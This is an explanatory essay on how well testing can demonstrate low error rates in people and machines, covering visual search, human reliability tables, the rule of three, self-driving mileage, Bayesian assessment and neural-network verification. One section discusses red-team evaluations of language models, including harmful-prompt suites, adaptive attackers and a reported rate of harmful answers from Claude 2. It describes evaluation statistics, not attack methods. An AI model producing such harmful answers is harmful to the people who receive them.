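People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered displays for tools, somewhat as a baggage screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. The displays were equally hard in each case, but people who rarely found a tool gave up sooner.

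Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had pressed the "no" key out of habit and noticed too late. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe showed in 2009 that many misses remained in harder searches resembling baggage screening, even when people could correct themselves. Later studies also found the effect in trained airport screeners and in doctors reading breast scans.

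Most accuracy tests contain a much higher proportion of targets than real work does, because a realistic mix would waste the experts' time. If one scan in 200 shows a tumour, a reader must look at 10,000 scans to see 50 tumours. If half the scans show one, the reader needs only 100, but the test probably understates the share of tumours the reader misses at work. It may also overstate false alarms, since people become less willing to answer "yes" when targets are rare. When a network with fixed weights reads each scan separately, its answer doesn't depend on the scans before it, so a target-rich test tends to make people's miss rate look better relative to a model's than it would at work.

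The proportion of matching pairs also affects how often a declared match is wrong, even if examiners behave the same way. In the 2025 fingerprint study, 20 of each examiner's 100 pairs matched, and To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that participants did not know this proportion. Examiners declared a match on 62.6% of the matching pairs and 0.2% of the others. Per 100 pairs, that is about 12.5 correct declarations and 0.16 false ones, so about one declared match in 80 is wrong. If only one pair in 100 matched, the same rates would give 0.63 correct declarations and 0.2 false ones, and about one declared match in four would be wrong.

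### Estimating errors from tables

Nuclear accidents are too rare to show how often operators mishandle them, so engineers estimate error rates using *human reliability analysis*. They break a job into tasks, take a basic error probability for each type of task from a table, and adjust it for the conditions. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the classic version, known as THERP, in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In their tables, the chance that someone following a written list leaves out a given step is 1 in 1,000 if the list is short and has boxes to tick, and 1 in 100 if it is long and has no boxes.

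A simpler method from 2005, SPAR-H, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress and training. Suppose an operator has to diagnose a fault in a reactor's cooling system:

| Conditions | Calculation | Probability of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 1% |
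| Barely enough time | 0.01 × 10 | 10% |
| Barely enough time, high stress | 0.01 × 10 × 2 | 20% |
| Barely enough time, high stress, little training | 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 2, then corrected | 67% |

The last product is 2, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H avoids this by applying a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable. If p is the basic probability and F is the product of the factors, the corrected probability is pF / (p(F − 1) + 1). Here that is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67.

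Aviation uses related methods. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, adapted one called HEART for air traffic controllers. Airlines also put trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record errors, and promise crews confidentiality. This produces counts of errors instead of estimates.

Evidence that the tables are accurate is modest. In a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues, 30 British analysts used three such methods to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks whose real error rates the researchers knew. Of the estimates, 72% were within a factor of ten of the real rate and 38% were within a factor of three. If an estimate of 1% is within a factor of ten, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

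An international study later compared analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 crews in a reactor simulator at Halden, Norway, and the predictions varied widely. A follow-up in the United States found that teams applying the same method to the same emergency could reach quite different results. Fourteen crews are also too few to check small probabilities. If each crew had a one in 1,000 chance of failing a task, all 14 would succeed nearly 99% of the time, and they would probably all succeed even if the chance were one in 100. These methods can help engineers find the steps most likely to go wrong, but the estimates are too uncertain for a close comparison of human and machine reliability.

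### Why each person takes so few tests

The fingerprint examiners had several weeks to judge about 100 pairs. At 100 pairs a month, one examiner would need more than eight years to judge 10,000, and would gain eight years of practice during the test. Working faster would not help much, because fatigue would also change the examiner's performance.

Repeat readings take even longer to collect, because readers need time to forget the cases. In *Interreader and Intrareader Reproducibility of 18F-Flotufolastat Image Interpretation*, doctors waited at least four weeks before rereading prostate cancer scans, with 70 repeats from one trial and 78 from another. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, each pathologist read one set of 48 skin biopsy slides twice, at least eight months apart. Shorter intervals may sometimes be enough. When fingerprint examiners happened to see the same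 crime-scene print twice within days, 92.2% of their verdicts on whether it was usable stayed the same, compared with 89.7% after seven months. If they had recognised many of the prints, the first figure would probably have been much higher.

Practical and ethical constraints further limit the amount of testing. Pathologists who spend time on test slides have less time for patient care. Participation is normally voluntary, and volunteers may be unusually good or unusually confident. To recruit examiners, Ulery and colleagues promised anonymity, so lawyers cannot look up how a particular examiner did.

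### What stands in for mass testing

Nobody can test a professional on a million cases, so employers and regulators instead ask for qualifications, license people, supervise beginners, have colleagues check important decisions, and punish negligence. Some of these measures select people who are likely to be reliable, and others limit the harm when someone fails.

Qualifications are a weak measure of reliability. In the 2011 fingerprint study, certified examiners reached more correct conclusions than uncertified ones, but they wrongly ruled out matches about as often. Three of the five people who declared false matches were certified. Length of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy. The pathologists on the longer training course could earn their certificate with 85% agreement on each of four measures, a level that a buyer of diagnostic software would be unlikely to accept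 as proof of reliability.

Accountability gives doctors a reason to take care and to ask for help with doubtful cases, because they could lose their licences. Those who keep making serious mistakes may also have to stop practising. But this depends on somebody discovering the mistakes, and it works best for failures that are obvious and easy to trace to one person.

Of the ways to catch human errors, a second check has the best evidence. In the *Miami-Dade Research Study*, fingerprint examiners working alone declared false matches at a rate of 3.0% and wrongly ruled out matches at a rate of 7.5%. When a second examiner checked, the rates were 0.0% and 2.9%. (The 3.0% rate is about 20 times the rate in the 2011 study, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of prints and the method of counting.) Ulery and colleagues estimate from their retest that a second examiner who didn't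 know the first one's verdict would have caught 81% of wrong exclusions. Examiners who looked at the same prints again months later caught 69.9% of their own.

When two people judge the same case, their errors are often not independent. In a 2011 study, fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the matching pairs they were shown. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude the same matching pair 0.28% of the time. The study's estimate was 0.85%, three times as high, because some prints mislead almost everyone. So when one examiner wrongly excluded a pair, a second had about a 16% chance of doing the same. Swain and Guttmann's handbook has formulas for the chance that a second person repeats an error. For a 5.3% error rate, they give 10% if the dependence between the two people is low and 19% if it is moderate, so the fingerprint result falls between low and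 moderate dependence.

Rules can make people more consistent. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by more than three and a half years on average. A 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and variation between judges fell significantly. After the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005, the disparity doubled, according to strategy+business.

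How much of the measured reliability is due to the individual, rather than to checks by others, depends on the kind of error. Many fingerprint laboratories have a second examiner check every declared match but not every exclusion, because there are so many exclusions. Such a laboratory can be much more reliable than its individual examiners at avoiding false matches, but only about as reliable as the examiner who took the case at avoiding missed ones.

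## How many tests a claim about rare failures needs

A fingerprint examiner's clean record on a few dozen pairs is only weak evidence of a low error rate. The strength of such evidence depends on how likely a less reliable person or system would be to produce the same record.

### The rule of three

A system that fails on a fraction p of cases passes any one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

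To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, a tester must run n tests without a failure, where n is large enough that a system failing at rate p would pass them all only 5% of the time. That means (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

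| Failure rate to rule out (p) | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Chance that a system failing at this rate passes 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 99% |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 99.999% |

A 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a system that passed has a failure rate above p also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

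The rule applies only to a run with no failures. After one failure, the tester needs about 4.7/p tests in total to support the same claim, and after two, about 6.3/p. The tester must also draw the cases from the distribution the system will face in operation and recognise every failure.

### What a million clean runs are worth

Suppose a professional judges 20 cases a day on 220 days a year, someone checks every answer, and every answer is right. One year's 4,400 cases support, at best, the claim that the person's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,500. A 40-year career without an error would support a rate below about 1 in 59,000, if the person's skill never changed.

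If a model passes a million tests without failing, the results support the claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 330,000. The professional would need 227 years to judge that many cases, so the upper limit supported by one year of their work is about 230 times higher. For failures that occur once in 1,000 or 10,000 cases, a tester can therefore learn far more about a model than about any one person.

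Testing many copies of a network in parallel stops being practical well before it can show the low failure rates that safety-critical engineering requires. Supporting a claim of less than one failure per billion hours, a common requirement for critical aircraft systems, takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand copies would still need 34 years and a million copies about four months, and every copy would have to face realistic conditions throughout.

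### The case against relying on tests alone

Two papers from 1993 set out this difficulty for ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA consider a control computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure on a single unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

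Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by testing a program, fixing each bug as it appeared, and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

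Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained that frequent faults appear first, so the ones that remain are rare and removing each one improves the program less. Their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failure.

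A failure rate of one per billion hours matters even though nobody needs a single machine to run that long, because an airline fleet accumulates hours quickly. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

Other kinds of evidence also leave doubt about whether a system is reliable enough. Suppose a company's methods have produced ten systems, all of them reliable enough. With no other information, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), with n = 10, gives a probability of 11/12 that the next will be too, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it won't. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

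Butler and Finelli allowed one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and each test runs quickly, testers can cover years of service in a short time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet their target, and one that receives one input a month would need 16 days. They thought this would help little with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. But a model that reads a few scans an hour in a clinic is much closer to the slower systems in their example.

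They added that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. This is the main limit on testing a model that reads scans. However many copies of the model a hospital runs, it can check their answers only for the limited number of patients whose diagnoses it has confirmed.

When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject 18 years later, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they observe that the main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and the scoring correct. If there is one chance in 100 that the scoring program can't recognise a certain kind of failure, more runs will not reduce that doubt. They also say that the lowest failure rate a test can support depends on the system, the evidence and the money available, and reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that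 no test can support a rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, applies the rule of three to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

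Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. The relative random error in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. Cars as safe as human drivers would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

Showing that the cars are safer also takes a long time if the improvement is modest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take about 5 billion miles for cars that are 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is about 54 with human drivers and 43 with the safer cars. Random variation alone can produce a gap of that size, so the safer cars would still have only about an even chance of passing the statistical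 test.

The number of miles needed depends heavily on the type of failure. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars cause injuries no more often than human drivers do. Data on minor crashes accumulate even faster. But using those data to support a claim about deaths requires knowing the ratio of minor to fatal crashes, which may differ between machines and people.

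The average death rate for human driving is known precisely, but there is very little evidence about any individual driver's rate. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013. Chance would change a count that large by only about half a percent, so the average is far more precise than any estimate from testing a model could be. But someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers only 720,000 miles. If nobody dies, that record supports a rate of less than one death per 240,000 miles, which is nearly 400 times the average rate. Licensing authorities accept each driver with almost no direct evidence about that driver's fatal errors because they know how drivers in general perform.

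### What prior evidence buys

Engineers often know something about a system before its first road test, for example from running it in simulation or proving that its emergency stop works. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few engineers can justify a complete distribution, and when testing produces no failures, details of the prior that they chose for convenience can decide the result.

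Zhao and colleagues avoid this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The engineer states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than some design goal. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim.

Call the design goal ε, the prior confidence in it θ, and the failure rate to rule out p, where p is larger than ε. When there have been no failures, the worst prior has only two points. It places all of θ exactly at ε, because any better system would be more likely to produce a clean run. It places the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a much worse system would probably have failed during testing and given itself away. After n clean miles, the confidence that the failure rate is below p is then

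θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

In the worked example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the designers aimed for cars 100 times safer. The engineers are 90% confident they succeeded, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose the cars then drive 69 million miles without a death. Cars that met the goal would do this about 99% of the time, compared with about 47% for cars as dangerous as human drivers. The record is therefore 2.1 times as likely if the cars met the goal, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, or 95%.

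| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The figures for 10% and 90% come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two come from the formula. An engineer who starts 50% confident needs almost the same mileage as in the RAND calculation. One who starts 95% confident needs no road testing, because that prior belief already meets the standard. Raising the initial confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the required testing by three-quarters, so a company has a strong incentive to overstate it.

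That confidence has to come from evidence other than the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation and the past record of similar systems that passed similar checks. They also suggest giving the car a separate safety system that does little more than stop it. Such a system can be simple enough to work without machine learning, and engineers can then verify it by established methods. The argument is much weaker for a language model that acts alone, since nobody can verify its weights by those methods.

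If the engineer's only prior belief is about the goal ε, the method cannot support a claim better than ε, however many miles the cars drive without a death. It also stops reducing the number of miles needed once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, an engineer who started with 90% confidence would need about 79 billion miles to support the claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

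A software update weakens the earlier evidence. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the company releases version B. If the engineers are certain that B is no worse than A, the old miles count in full. If they are 99% sure, B needs another 19 million clean miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than A needed, because they have less reason to trust B before testing than they had to trust A. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for a British defence laboratory, think it is probably infeasible to use an old network's tests as evidence for a retrained one, because nobody can explain how the two differ.

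### How far a clean result should move belief

The factor of 2.1 in the driving example is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis. Kaur uses likelihood ratios to judge red-team evaluations of language models, in which testers send prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Developers often report that a model produced no harmful answers, without saying how much evidence that provides.

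Suppose one model gives harmful answers at a rate p_u and a safer one does so at a lower rate p_s. The first gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts with probability (1 − p_u)^n, and the second with probability (1 − p_s)^n. The likelihood ratio for this result is the first probability divided by the second, [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means it strongly favours the safer model.

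AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a 0.1% harm rate has a 59% chance of passing all of them, and a model with a 0.05% rate has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought they were equally likely to have either model before the test should still give the riskier one a 44% chance after a perfect score. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the chances of a perfect score are 0.5% and 7.4%. The ratio is then 0.07, and a perfect score lowers the chance of having the riskier model from 50% to about 7%.

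For small rates the ratio is close to e^(−n(p_u − p_s)), so the number of prompts needed for a given strength of evidence rises tenfold each time the harm rates fall tenfold. In this table the safer model always has half the harm rate of the riskier one:

| Harm rate of the riskier model | Shift in the odds after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold | Clean prompts needed to shift them a hundredfold |
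|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 times | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is safe, the test results must shift those odds a hundredfold to justify release. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is ample if the harm rate is 1% but far too few if it is 0.01%.

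These figures depend on which failure rates the tester compares. It takes fewer tests to distinguish a risky model from one that never gives a harmful answer than from one that gives harmful answers half as often. Even so, 520 clean prompts would shift the odds between a perfect model and one with a harm rate of 0.1% by a factor of only 1.7. For a failure rate of p, the rule of three requires 3/p clean tests. These shift the odds by a factor of 20 if the alternative is a perfect system, but only about 4.5 if the alternative fails half as often.

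Kaur also finds that above a harm rate of about 0.13%, getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts is stronger evidence than getting one. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the riskier model would give about five harmful answers on average and the safer one between two and three, so a single harmful answer also favours the safer model, though less strongly than none. At much lower rates, the riskier model is nearly twice as likely to give exactly one harmful answer, so that result favours it, while getting none is almost no evidence either way.

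A skilled attacker can learn more from one failed campaign than from thousands of fixed prompts, provided the attacker nearly always succeeds against unsafe models and rarely succeeds against safe ones. Kaur counts such a campaign as one test, however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the model's last answer.

### When the tests resemble one another

All these calculations assume independent tests. Test writers often produce prompts by rewording a smaller number of originals, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of rewordings and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The correlation is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if the whole family always passes or fails together. Dividing the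 number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of tests.

In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. A suite of 520 such prompts therefore gives about as much information as 153 independent ones. If none of them produces a harmful response, the rule of three supports a harm rate below about 2%, rather than the 0.6% that 520 independent prompts would support. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the families for a formal claim.

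The effect is much greater for very large suites. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 situations and rewords each one 1,000 times, again with a correlation of 0.1. The million tests are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones, so a run with no failures supports a failure rate below about 1 in 3,300, compared with 1 in 330,000 if all the tests were independent. Improving the bound much further requires new situations, because rewording can never raise the effective number of tests above the number of situations divided by ρ, which is 10,000 here.

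Published results often omit what a reader needs to make this correction. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, only about half of the model's responses were worse than the refusal. As Kaur points out, the report gives the share of prompts that produced a bad response but not the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate users would experience.

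Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, who both worked on the driving calculation, give a way to assess reliability without assuming independent tests in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). The assessor states a probability that the tests are correlated, and the calculation takes it into account. The model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in clusters.

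*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a system that passes 100,000 tests and has a design goal of one failure in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, the same record supports only a rate below 1 in 10.

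Even a small doubt about whether test results are independent matters, because if they are perfectly correlated, a system that passes the first test will pass all the others, however unreliable it is. If the tests are independent, a system that exactly meets the goal has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 of them. The longer a system goes without failing, the better perfect correlation explains its record, so beyond some point each additional pass lowers the assessor's confidence. This does not happen if the system might have no faults at all, since a faultless system would also pass every test. Even then, an assessor who starts with 70% confidence that the system is faultless and a 5% doubt about correlation could never get much above 93%.

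These are worst cases because the method assigns all the doubt to the most damaging kind of correlation. Resetting a model before every test prevents one failure from causing the next. But Salako and Zhao point to other causes of correlation that resetting doesn't remove, such as a suite that happens to contain only easy cases or a scoring program that misses real failures. Either would keep producing passes however long the testing continued.

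A few failures can make a long record more convincing, because perfectly correlated tests would have all passed or all failed. But many more clean tests are then needed to support the claim. An easier check, which Kaur recommends for red-team evaluations, is to run the same procedure on a model that is known to misbehave. If that model also gets a clean result, the test is faulty.

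## What a test suite covers

A million passed tests are weak evidence of reliability if they all come from a narrow range of the situations a system will meet. *Coverage* measures how much of the set of possible inputs, a list of situations or the network's internal states a test suite reaches. For a few small networks, testers can cover every possible input.

### Running every input

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers computed the best advisory for millions of situations and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to reproduce the table. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft,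 the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

These readings vary continuously, so no test can cover them all. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) rounded each reading to the nearest value in the table before it entered the network. The table's 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four values for each of the two speeds give 860,672 possible inputs. They trained two networks of this type on an open-source version of the table, and a single processor core ran the larger one on every input in 0.87 seconds. The system on the aircraft would round readings in the same way, so any reading within the table's range would produce an input that had been tested.

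This tests every input, so the results are exact. The larger network gave the same advisory as the table for 98.54% of inputs and a different one for about 12,600. A tester can also check all the outputs against any safety rule, such as never reporting "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. But the 98.54% figure doesn't measure reliability in flight, because it weights every input equally rather than by how often it occurs in flight. It also measures only agreement with the table, which may itself be wrong.

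### Proving a property without running the inputs

Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call this testing exhaustive, which here can only mean that it covered very many inputs. They point out that it can't rule out faults between the tested points. They instead used *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated region.

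Reluplex relies on the simple arithmetic inside the network. Each of the network's 300 internal units adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which units pass on zero, the rest of the calculation is linear, and standard methods solve it quickly. There are 2^300, or about 10^90, ways to fix the units, which is too many to try. Reluplex instead searches for an input that violates the property and considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to, often for only about a tenth of the units. If the search rules out every case, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the search produces an input on which the network fails.

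Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved one of them, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, on all 42 networks they tested for it. They proved another, about distant and slower aircraft, on 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but the program ran out of time on four others. One search found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, a fault that the developers planned to remove by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict, which shows that the usefulness of a proof depends on the property chosen.

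Most current verifiers work with ranges, a method that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, the range that each unit's output must fall within. If the final range contains no failure, this proves that no input in the region causes one.

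The ranges can be too wide. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1, one unit computes a + b, and another computes a − b. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, b cancels and the true answer is 2a, which also lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that kept only the two ranges would give a range of −4 to 4, because the ranges don't record that both units depend on the same b. This extra width grows from layer to layer. Better methods track how each unit depends on the original inputs. If the ranges are still too wide, they divide the region into smaller pieces and compute the ranges for each piece. When time runs out, the verifier reports "unknown".

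### What verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests these verification methods. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 contest compared 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, settled 3,108.

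Those cases give an idea of what verifiers can prove about networks of different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advisory is acceptable throughout a region of flight situations |
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state within set limits |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
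| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel may change slightly |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels, from one to all 150,528, may change slightly |

The 94% success rate is for cases that researchers, including some of the competitors, proposed. For several sets, they filtered out cases that were too easy, so verifiers may not be able to settle 94% of the questions a user might have. For the sentence classifier, the verifiers checked only a small network that reads a language model's output, not the language model itself.

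Most of the image cases concern *local robustness*, meaning that an image's label stays the same for every image within a small distance of it. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network trained to make this property easier to prove, on a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0%, a verifier proved that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2% of images correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. The proofs cover small changes to known images, so they don't show how the network will do on a new photograph.

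Formal verification of large language models is still far out of reach. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, closing a quotation mark, in a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers a mechanism built to replace the model's own, and it holds only for a declared set of prompts. The researchers kept a record of a counterexample, a prompt outside that set for which the result fails.

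Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Many verifiers also analyze networks as if arithmetic were exact, but chips round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check the program as it runs, including rounding, and found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what these tools could handle. Jia and Rinard's method avoids the rounding mismatch because it runs the real program.

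### Trading computation for understanding

A researcher who knows how a network works can also prove a guarantee about its overall accuracy without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task small enough to check by brute force. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs.

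Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. Here the network gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. A proof that uses only the network's general structure can consider combinations of three numbers instead of four. Proofs that also use the details of the procedure need still less computation:

| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
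|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's structure | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of its procedure | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee falls because the researchers' account of the procedure is incomplete. A valid proof has to assume that whatever they can't explain does as much damage as possible, and these assumptions add up across the parts of the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers use this to test their understanding, since a more faithful explanation gives a stronger guarantee from a shorter proof. But a 70% guarantee is of little use as evidence of reliability for a network that is right 99.92% of the time, and nobody has a nearly complete account of a large model.

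### Why enumeration fails elsewhere

If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image could only be black or white, rather than a shade of grey, there would still be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive (10^5)^50 = 10^250 different prompts of 50 tokens. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^26 tests.

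Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but the rest are too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^50 prompts, which would take the same computer about 3 × 10^33 years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the general rule that proving a property from inputs and outputs alone takes, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs. The only way around this is to find structure in the inputs or the network that lets one argument cover many inputs. Testers of larger systems therefore measure coverage of something smaller than the input space.

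### Lists of situations

The simplest substitute is a list of the situations or requirements that matter, with at least one test for each. Driving examiners use such lists to test people. The lists are most clearly useful when the system has left out one of these situations or requirements altogether.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) studies this in ordinary programs written by language models. In one task, the model has to write a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the program omits the last rule. Two tests with n smaller than m can run every line and pass, because there is no line for the missing rule. A tester working from the list of requirements would see that no test covers that rule.

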